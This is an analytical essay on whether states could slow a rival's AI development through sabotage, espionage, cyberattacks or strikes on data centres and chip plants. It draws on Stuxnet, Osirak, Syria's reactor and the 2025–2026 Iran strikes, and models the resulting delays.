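An insider can do damage directly and tell the attacker whether an earlier operation worked. Dean assumes that in late 2024 about five of the thousand people with broad access to secrets at the leading American company were leaking them to China, roughly the same rate as in the Manhattan Project. In January 2025, ten participants in a security forecasting session estimated a 50 percent chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person despite screening, and about a 32 percent chance for a Chinese project. These are guesses by a small group,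 but the history of espionage makes them plausible.

A saboteur might also try to make a developer distrust a model that works, perhaps with a false claim of tampering like the one Delaney described. This would discourage a government from using the model. It would also slow development if the company relied on the model to write code and run experiments, because engineers would have to check its work or go back to an older version.

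### What Stuxnet did to Iran

Stuxnet, malicious software developed mainly by the United States and Israel, is the best-documented precedent. It attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to supporting an Israeli air strike or relying on negotiations that might fail. Preparation took several years. The software changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing operators normal readings it had recorded weeks before. The plant's managers concluded that their own staff had made mistakes.

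The usual estimate of Stuxnet's damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from the quarterly inspection reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used these reports to show that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. They thought Stuxnet could well have been the cause, but they could not confirm that Natanz used the type of equipment Stuxnet targeted. Iran's centrifuges were also fragile. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent could fail in a year without any sabotage, or more than 800 at the plant's peak size.

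A New York Times account, quoted by PBS (2012), also reports the loss of nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running, but dates it to a few weeks after Stuxnet became public in 2010, months later than the replacements in the IAEA data. The two accounts may describe separate losses, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Estimates of the delay differ even more. Internal Obama administration estimates put it at 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted this, since by 2012 Iran had enough enriched uranium for five or more weapons with further enrichment. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the attack may even have benefited Tehran on balance. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms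 in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Iran might have enriched even more uranium without Stuxnet, so its growing stockpile does not prove that the attack failed. Albright and colleagues noted that output rose while the centrifuges were breaking but remained far below what the machines were designed to produce. David Sanger, the journalist who published the official two-year estimate, told WGBH (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built far better centrifuges. But that estimate came from a government that had run the operation, and outsiders have found little to support it. The public data better fit the political scientist Jon Lindsay's conclusion that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily.

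Some of the delay came from Iran's own reaction. Sanger reports that the Iranians fired people and took centrifuges offline while they looked for the cause. One official told Sanger that the purpose was "to make them feel stupid". An AI laboratory whose training runs kept failing might waste time in the same way, but it would also have good reason to suspect sabotage, partly because Stuxnet is so well known.

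After Stuxnet was discovered, President Obama decided to continue the operation, and two newer versions hit Natanz within weeks. But Iran recovered quickly. Hundreds of replacement centrifuges arrived despite sanctions that barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Daily Alert. Iran also built up its own cyber forces, which destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company in 2012 and disrupted American banks over the next year. Analysts disagree about whether the bank attacks were a response to Stuxnet or to sanctions. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. Israel and the United States still bombed the site five years later, so sabotage had only postponed the use of force.

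### Why covert methods wear out

Each discovered attack reveals part of the attacker's method. After Stuxnet was discovered, its developers could write new versions, but Iran knew what kind of attack to expect. They had also built the software specifically for Natanz, so nobody could simply reuse it against a different target.

Aanonsen describes Lennart Maschmeyer's theory that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, and that secrecy conflicts with all three. Stuxnet was destructive and closely controlled, but it took years to prepare. In 2019 the American military prepared an attack on Iranian missile control systems in only weeks, and its known effect was a security breach rather than physical destruction. Slow preparation would be a serious handicap against AI developers, who often replace their chips, software and training methods, because a tool built for one system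 might not be ready until that system was out of use.

Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, thinks this theory underrates what states could do. The effects of repeated operations can add up, a single operation can hit many systems at once, and governments may have held back because the stakes were too low. A government that feared superintelligence would consider the stakes very high, so past restraint is a poor guide to how far it would go. But it would have to keep finding new ways in as the developer closed the old ones.

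Experts still disagree about what Stuxnet achieved at Natanz, where damage was unusually easy to measure because inspectors published a count of the centrifuges every few months. AI laboratories have no such inspectors, so a state that sabotaged a training run might not learn whether the run had gone badly, or whether sabotage was the reason. It might then stop too early, or turn to missiles when the sabotage had worked.

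Sabotage that stays secret is also a poor warning. Managers at Natanz blamed their own staff for the damage, which prolonged it but gave Iran no reason to change its policy. Deterrence without attribution, which Hendrycks and Khoja argue is possible, works only on a developer that already expects to be attacked.

### How well AI developers are protected

RAND's work on model weights grades security by the strongest attacker a developer could reliably stop. Dean gives the scale as follows.

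| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million | About a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Years |

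A state that thought a rival was close to superintelligence would presumably mount a level 5 operation. In April 2025 Dean judged that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had level 2 security in December 2024, and Google perhaps level 3. Dean forecast that the leading American developer would reach level 3 by the end of 2026. Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is consistent with this. Its ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against criminals, company insiders and broad, untargeted attacks by states. The company expects to need a higher standard against states that specifically try to steal its weights.

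The 2026 assessments describe a similar gap. Lohn calls many American AI companies "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Thiergart and colleagues, whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, aim to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and warn that secure buildings and chips take years to prepare. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Several of the team work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies, and they disclose that some of their recommendations could bring it business. They do not list the top priority, which is a government policy, among the recommendations that match Irregular's services.

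Several researchers told the Harrises that security at frontier laboratories had improved somewhat over the previous year, but the Harrises still call it completely inadequate against states. One former OpenAI researcher described a vulnerability that the company had left open for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The Harrises heard of a theft of intellectual property from a leading company's AI data centre, but they don't name the company or say what the thieves took.

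Most of this evidence concerns theft, and a laboratory can be much better protected against theft than against sabotage. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets different building rules depending on whether a site's owner worries only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage. A capable state could probably enter most leading laboratories today, but it is much less certain that it could then cause a long delay.

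### How AI changes attack and defence

AI systems have become good at finding flaws in software. Lohn notes that in 2025 a system from the company XBow beat every human to the top of a leaderboard for reporting flaws. A Chinese attacker used Anthropic's models to run a series of real intrusions. The tools were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches, which is a problem for defenders who rely on several imperfect layers of protection.

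Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair flaws first. They have difficulty installing the repairs, because some computers cannot easily be shut down and a faulty update can crash them. Meanwhile, an attacker can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, and AI makes this faster. In April 2026, Lohn thought it was still unclear which side would benefit more. A frontier developer is better placed than most defenders because it controls its own systems and has the best models before anyone else.

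Dean has made the most specific forecast of how much sabotage could slow AI research. In that forecast, sabotage slows each side by 1 or 2 percent at the end of 2026. A year later, American sabotage slows the Chinese project by 40 percent, while Chinese sabotage slows the American one by 5 percent. A 40 percent slowdown that lasted three months would delay a project by about five weeks.

The large American effect depends on a very large advantage in AI hacking. In the scenario, American systems can by then handle hacking tasks 50 times as long as Chinese systems can. The ten forecasting participants thought a roughly 23-fold advantage would let the United States gain an extra month's lead within three months. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind, and whether that amounts to such an advantage depends on how fast the technology is moving. Dean tentatively expects defenders to gain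 the advantage over attackers in 2028. If so, sabotage could extend the leading side's lead for a while, but could do very little for the side that is behind, which has the strongest motive to use it.

### Whether weaker security would make deterrence safer

Some supporters of deterrence want AI projects to remain vulnerable to hacking and sabotage. The main reason, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that if developers became very hard to disrupt in these ways, a rival could stop them only by threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

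The argument assumes that covert sabotage would satisfy the rival, as it did for some years at Natanz. Aanonsen describes a theory that cyberattacks release pressure by giving leaders an option short of war, but doubts that they can substitute for force by themselves. A slowdown of a few percent would not reassure a government that expected to be dominated within a year, and the government might move on to missiles anyway.

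Weak security would help thieves more reliably than saboteurs. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the deterrence strategy and suggests that stealing model weights is itself sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. Theft might calm a rival that fears falling behind, but it would add to worries about loss of control, since two projects would then have the dangerous model.

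In principle, a developer could block the theft of a model's weights while remaining open to sabotage. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. That limit would not stop an attack on the power supply. But the most valuable research ideas take up only kilobytes, and an employee can memorize them, so a laboratory that left itself open to foreign agents would lose those ideas. The risk from criminals would also grow, since AI is likely to narrow the gap between level 3 and level 4 attackers.

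The United States also couldn't assume that China would leave its own projects open in return. Dean expects China to move its researchers to an isolated site for fear of American cyberattacks. The case for letting rivals see more is stronger. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a state might attack the wrong data centre because its opponent had begun to hide its most advanced work. Inspections or shared information could reduce that risk without making either side's systems easier to break into.

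## How much delay physical strikes could buy

A government that found sabotage too weak or too slow could attack a rival's AI infrastructure openly. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, a 2026 essay summarising a longer paper, models the resulting delay and gives the most detailed public estimate of it. The essay was probably written by Felix Choussat.

The essay concludes that even extensive attacks on compute would delay but not stop a determined country, by roughly one to five years. In its critique of MAIM, MIRI had already questioned whether sabotage could deny a state progress. The model adds an estimate of the delay, which depends heavily on forecasts of how compute and software will grow.

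### A model of attacks on compute

The model measures effective compute, which combines the amount of computation chips perform with the efficiency of the algorithms they run. A new algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the computation doubles the effective compute of every chip. The author sets the effective compute a developer would need for each milestone, then calculates how long an attack would delay the developer in reaching it. The milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, and include a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence.

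Dean's compute forecast provides the growth in the world's total compute, and Epoch AI's data provide each country's share and how that share is divided between large and small sites. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute. The author lowers this to 9 percent by the date of the attack, assuming that the United States will by then have partly closed the routes by which China buys, smuggles or remotely rents American chips. Another model from the AI Futures Project estimates how fast algorithms improve as compute grows. Algorithmic progress depends on compute because researchers need chips to test their ideas and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that help them.

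The smallest attacks in the model hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute has very little effect on its timetable, because the country adds more compute each year than it did the year before. Attacking chip production makes the peak delay almost ten times as long. Attacking both adds little to that peak, but it still works when the milestone is close, whereas attacking production alone has lost most of its effect by then.

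In the largest scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the country's compute at the start and then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month, which causes a much longer delay. Extra compute brings diminishing returns to research, so as a developer's supply approaches zero, each chip lost slows its research more.

An attack in the final year before superintelligence gains at most three years in any of these scenarios, so the longer delays in the range require an earlier attack. The attacker would also have to hit at least several dozen sites, some with several separate buildings. Bombing that many sites in a nuclear-armed country would look like the start of a war. The author thinks a government would be more willing to attack if a handful of sites were enough, because it could then present the strike as limited and offer to negotiate.

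The author infers that threatening strikes cannot halt AI development indefinitely, and recommends more research on whether lesser threats, such as cyberattacks and sanctions, would deter anyone.

### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates why so much destruction causes so little delay. It is separate from the published model and counts only chips.

Let a country's stock of compute be 1 on the day of the attack, and let it grow by a factor g each year, so that without an attack it would be g^t after t years. The strike destroys a share f of the stock but does not affect the supply of new chips. The country then has g^t − f. It would have reached some level L after ln(L)/ln(g) years, and it now needs ln(L + f)/ln(g) years. The difference is the delay:

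delay in years = ln((L + f)/L) / ln(g)

Suppose a country's compute multiplies by 2.5 each year (g = 2.5) and the strike destroys 90 percent of it (f = 0.9). A project that needs only as much compute as the country had on the day of the attack (L = 1) loses about eight months. A project that needs as much as the country would have had a year later without the strike (L = 2.5) loses about four months, because the destroyed chips would have been a smaller part of that total.

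Destroying everything would hardly lengthen the delay. As long as the project needs at least as much compute as the country had before the attack, (L + f)/L cannot exceed 2, so a single strike can never delay the project by more than the time compute takes to double, which is nine months at this growth rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI development, assumes in its example that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, the eight-month delay falls to between five and six months. If growth slowed to 50 percent a year, perhaps because of an electricity shortage, the same strike would cause a delay of about 19 months.

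The formula leaves out better algorithms, which would shorten the delay, and the time needed to rebuild, which would lengthen it. New chips are useful only if buildings and power are ready for them, and a strike on data centres would destroy some of both.

### Stopping chip production

An attacker could prevent rapid growth in compute by destroying the plants that make and package the most advanced chips. According to the essay, there are at most ten such plants, and losing them would probably remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years, even if the makers of memory chips and of chip-printing machines survived.

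If the attack cuts the supply of new chips by 90 percent but leaves existing data centres intact, the country's compute after t years is 1 + 0.1(g^t − 1) times its pre-attack level. If the attack also destroys 90 percent of existing compute, the multiple is 0.1g^t. With g = 2.5, the delays are as follows.

| When the project would have had enough compute | Delay if 90% of existing compute is destroyed | Delay if 90% of new chips are lost | Delay if both happen |
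|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the attack | 8 months | None | 2.5 years |
| One year later | 4 months | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| Three years later | Under 1 month | 2.4 years | 2.5 years |

These figures assume that the plants stay out of action for the whole period, which in the bottom row is more than five years. If their owners repaired them sooner, the delays in the last two columns would be shorter. As in the published model, losing production delays the project far more than losing data centres, except when the project already has the chips it needs.

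Timing matters because an attack on a plant affects only chips that have not yet been made. At this growth rate, about 94 percent of the chips a project needs are still unmade three years before it is due to have enough compute. The share falls to 60 percent a year before that date and about 7 percent a month before.

The earlier a government strikes, however, the weaker its evidence of danger. Three years ahead, it would have to bomb chip plants on the basis of a forecast, when the models in use might look like ordinary commercial products. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate of 18 months between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A government that waited for the engineering milestone as better evidence would have at most those 18 months to detect it, believe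 it and act. In the illustration, stopping production at the start of that period would still gain more than two years. The published model is less encouraging. Its benefit levels off at about the time that powerful models appear, probably because fast software progress reduces the number of new chips the developer needs to finish.

The earlier attack would also do the most harm to bystanders, because the same plants make advanced processors for many other products and countries, and for the attacker too if it buys from them. A war unrelated to AI could also restrict the supply of chips by accident, even if no one attacks a plant. Small Wars Journal reports that the Iran war left Qatar, which supplies more than 38 percent of the world's helium, unable to export the liquid helium that chip plants use for cooling.

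### How a defender could recover

The estimated delays are short mainly because sites can be rebuilt, but rebuilding could take longer than calculated. A site whose power connection survived would have an advantage over a new one. Replacement parts could be a bigger problem for the United States, because if China had launched the attack, it would presumably stop selling the components that the Harrises warned about.

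Developers could also prepare by spreading their chips over more sites, so that an attacker would have to hit more targets for the same effect. But dispersal would cost money and slow down training, because large sites have advantages such as faster communication between chips and easier access to power. Ordinary data centres are also poorly suited to housing the chips. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a rack of AI chips draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Owners would have to rebuild older centres before they could run such equipment.

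Some of the new sites could be abroad, but those would carry risks of their own. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments could become dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, and the company expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets*.

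*Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training across many sites will eventually make big data centres unnecessary, even for advances beyond the current frontier. If that happens, an attacker will no longer have a few dozen large sites to target. Other states will also find it harder to see what a developer is doing, which will make it harder to carry out inspections or time strikes well.

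Burial gives stronger protection but can cover less compute. As Hendrycks and Khoja noted, whole data centres are hard to bury, and a buried site would still need power and cooling from outside. A government might bury enough chips to keep its most important experiments going, but it would have to start years in advance. Trained models are much easier to protect, because their weights fit on portable drives. A country that kept copies elsewhere would still have its models if its data centres were destroyed.

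State control of compute makes a larger difference in the model. In this scenario, the government gives the leading company 90 percent of the country's surviving compute and of any built later. The company uses all of it for research, whereas before the attack it spent 37 percent of its compute on serving customers. Pooling compute in this way almost cancels the effect of an attack on both data centres and chip production.

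Suppose the leading company holds a quarter of its country's compute and spends 63 percent of that on research, which is about 16 percent of the national total. A strike then destroys 90 percent of all the compute in the country. If the government pools what survives, the company has 9 percent of the former total for research. It loses a little over 40 percent of its research compute, rather than the 90 percent it would have lost without pooling. If the attacker had hit only the chip plants, the existing chips would be intact, and pooling would give the company nearly six times its original research compute. A blockade or a strike on chip production could therefore speed up the project it was meant to delay, at least at first.

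Pooling the country's chips would deprive businesses and public services of most of the AI they rely on, just as they were dealing with the effects of an attack. A government can gain from pooling only once, and it gains less if the leading company already controls most of the country's chips. Chips scattered across many former owners' sites are harder to use for one large training run, although they can still run experiments and AI research assistants.

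The United States has begun to treat compute as a military asset. Defense.info describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that calls for more computing power, relies on private investment to help provide it, and presents it as a resource for fighting wars. The strategy stops well short of taking over companies' data centres, but it suggests that American officials would see the chips that survived an attack as a resource to mobilise.

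### Assumptions that could change the estimate

The published delay estimates are for a country that keeps racing, meaning that its government accepts the danger of further attacks and spends whatever it takes to stay on its original schedule for new compute. The author acknowledges that a strike would frighten private investors and insurers, who don't want to pay for billion-dollar targets, but thinks a government might replace their money because the attack would have shown how important the infrastructure is.

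That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which a government at war might need for other things. In the worked example, if the supply of new compute fell to half its planned level after the strike, a project that needed the amount of compute originally planned for a year later would be delayed by about 11 months instead of four. People who had just seen their cities or power supplies damaged might also demand negotiations. The attacker could not count on this, though, because an attack could just as easily convince the public that their country must finish first.

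Software progress is harder to predict. The essay predicts an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that no chip shortage can delay superintelligence for long. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as growing compute for experiments allows. It studies the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Under its assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper says that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

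The length of the delay depends heavily on which of these views is right. The paper estimates that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. In the worst case in the table above, the country loses 90 percent of both its existing compute and its new chips. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate after such an attack, the country would reach a given level of effective compute about one year late. If they stopped improving altogether, a milestone that had been one year away would be delayed by nearly four years. No one has tested what happens to AI research when a country suddenly loses most of its chips.

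No one knows how much effective compute superintelligence requires. *How powerful AIs get cheap* cites an estimate by Barnett and Besiroglu that 10³⁵ computing operations, about ten billion times the computation used for GPT-4, would be enough to train an AI that matched human scientific reasoning. The real threshold could be far lower. If so, a country might already have the chips it needs, and an attack on chip production would then come too late.

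The same article explains why a delay would be hard to make permanent. It projects that a leading company will be able to afford the training run for such a scientist by the early 2030s, and that the price will fall to a few million dollars by around 2040. A state trying to prevent this capability from ever appearing would face more potential developers every year, many of them too small to spot from the air.

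### The United States and China as attackers

An American attack on China would have fewer targets, because China has much less compute. The United States can also project military force over much greater distances, and it does not depend on Chinese plants for its own AI chips. The author still considers such an attack on a nuclear power enormously difficult.

The author considers a Chinese attack almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more sites, most of them across an ocean, with forces less able to operate so far from home. It could more easily reach the Taiwanese plants that supply American companies, but its own AI industry depends on chips from those plants, which it imports legally or smuggles. If the United States responded with similar strikes, China would end up further behind than before.

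China would find it hard to eliminate the American lead in compute through strikes, even if the United States did not respond. Suppose the United States held three-quarters of the world's compute and China held 9 percent. China would have to destroy 88 percent of the American total to draw level, and new American chips would soon restore the gap unless China also stopped their production.

A compute model may overstate how much delay an American attack would cause, however. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. A follower can learn from the leader's published methods and products, so it needs less compute than the leader did. The narrowing gap is only weak evidence about strikes, because export controls limit what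 China can buy, while an attack would take away chips its laboratories already use.

Other states would have different incentives. The essay mentions a nuclear power with no AI infrastructure of its own, which might threaten both countries' AI projects in order to gain time and a place in negotiations. It would have no data centres for them to strike in return, but it would still have much else to lose.

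### What the time would be worth

A government that attacks because it fears a rival's lead needs to delay the rival by more than the time it is behind. If it is two or three months behind, even the four-month delay in the worked example would let its best model catch up, provided its own laboratories escaped damage. It would still have fewer chips to run that model on, and the gain would be brief because the attacked country would be rebuilding, probably with much more government support than before.

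A government that fears loss of control has a harder goal, which is to gain time that researchers can use to make AI safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes the danger that accumulates every month a laboratory has a dangerous model in use from the danger of each step to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. A strike that keeps a laboratory using a dangerous model for longer increases the first danger. It reduces the second only if researchers learn something useful in the meantime, and they need compute for that too. In the paper's model, a laboratory at full speed gives 5 percent of its compute to safety. An attack on data centres would destroy that compute along with the rest.

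Unlike strikes that destroy chips, an agreed pause lets them accumulate while the laboratory waits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that the laboratory would then resume with more compute and pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds about 0.03 to a measure of accumulated hazard during the wait and removes about 0.20 afterwards. The AI Futures Project, however, considers the stockpile of chips dangerous because it could cause a very fast takeoff when an agreement ends. Destroying chips avoids the stockpile but lengthens the period in which laboratories work with dangerous models.

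The attacked country's response would probably matter more than either effect. The author expects it to move its leading projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence control, and to concentrate on capabilities that could defeat its attacker. Safety researchers would have more time, but they would be working on a secret weapons programme, with fewer chips and little chance of sharing their findings abroad.

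## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

No government is publicly known to have bombed data centres or chip plants to slow AI, so every estimate of how long such attacks would delay it comes from a model. The nearest historical evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which also depend on scarce equipment in large buildings. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states that had no nuclear weapons.

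Most attacks on nuclear programmes took place during wars that had already begun. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, setting production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water home the next year, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. Attacks outside an existing war are much rarer but closer to what writers on AI have in mind.

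### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak or Osiraq. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory in April 1979, damaging the reactor cores before delivery. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

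Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid, Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs". Ehud Barak, a later prime minister, claimed in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years.

That claim depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and the estimates Reiter collects differ widely. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about five kilograms.

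| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these. It thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough fissile material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

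Reiter doubts that Iraq could have secretly made plutonium for a bomb at the Osirak reactor. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used so much extra fuel that France would have noticed and stopped supplying it. On this account, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to have given Iraq a bomb.

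### Whether the raid delayed Iraq's bomb

After the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, imprisoned since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught Iraq how to disguise and disperse industrial sites. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone while weapons work continued elsewhere.

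*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) goes further than Reiter and concludes that the attack on Osirak set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but ten years later Iraq was still on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability, despite gross inefficiency.

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Iraq was doing before the 1981 raid. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability several people have attacked. David Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to think that Hamza exaggerated. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several scientists from the programme and, according to an article from USC Dornsife, called the effort before the raid "both directionless and disorganized".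 Her account is better supported. Saddam certainly wanted a bomb, and said in 1975 that buying the reactor was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, but this does not show that Iraq had a real programme to build one.

Tamsett makes the best case for the raid, arguing that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991 because it had lost the reactor. On this account, the loss pushed Iraq from plutonium into uranium enrichment, where it met supply and engineering problems it could not solve. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had not worked out how to design and deliver a weapon by 1991, so Iraq would have had no bomb by then with either material. The enrichment work was also advancing. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and a plan for 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. Albright estimates that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs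 by 1995.

The Gulf War stopped this work, so nobody knows when Iraq would have succeeded. The raid probably ended a slow effort under constant inspection and led Iraq to start a larger one hidden from inspectors. But that doesn't prove the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 and feared Israel's nuclear arsenal, so Saddam might have started a secret programme anyway. Barak's figure of 15 years looks much too high, since it would mean Iraq could have had a bomb almost as soon as the reactor started.

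### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the US air force could easily destroy the target, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". In fact, few leaders condemned the Israeli raid.

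Syria bulldozed the ruins of the reactor, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and there is no public sign that it ever built another. This is therefore the clearest success among the attacks, but nobody has measured the delay, and the civil war that began in 2011 makes it almost impossible to say what Syria would have done without the attack.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state at an early stage may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and may struggle to find new suppliers. A state with advanced technology can rebuild sooner and has a greater stake in doing so. Attacks on the most advanced programmes may even speed them up, the brief suggests. It named Iran as an example 14 years before the bombing of Iran.

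### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Both countries argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA, whose inspectors still had access to Iran's declared sites, had seen no credible sign of an organised effort to build one. But Iran had already enriched some uranium to 60 percent, not far below the roughly 90 percent needed for weapons.

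Official estimates of the delay ranged from months to years. President Trump said the main sites were "obliterated" (Reuters, 2025). An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, put the setback at a few months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

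Some of these officials were describing different things, since Iran could take years to replace whole plants but get a few groups of centrifuges running much sooner. A few might be enough, because the IAEA estimates that when the bombing started Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which would be sufficient for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Inspectors have been unable to verify that stockpile since. By November 2026, the only Iranian facility they had visited since the June 2025 war was the Bushehr power plant, according to an Associated Press story published by Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of further attacks. The IAEA is also worried about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the war. Inspectors were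 due to visit it on the day the bombing began and had to cancel. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

The delay did not satisfy the United States and Israel for long, and they went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command centres, air defences, missile sites and airfields. Nuclear facilities have been hit in this war too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This war had wider aims than the first, so it is a poorer test of what a preventive strike can do. But Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity in October, after seven months of fighting.

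Iran has repaired and fortified its sites. Satellite images from January 2026 show a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. The roof is not proof of centrifuges underneath, and it may be there to hide the work from satellites. In June Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, relayed a CNN report that Iran had collapsed the tunnels leading to its uranium and mined the entrances. In August Ynet's Hebrew edition reported that American intelligence nevertheless believed the stockpile at Isfahan was still within reach, and that experts thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year.

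Force has not produced a settlement either. In July American intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that by late August Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and the war was draining American weapons stocks.

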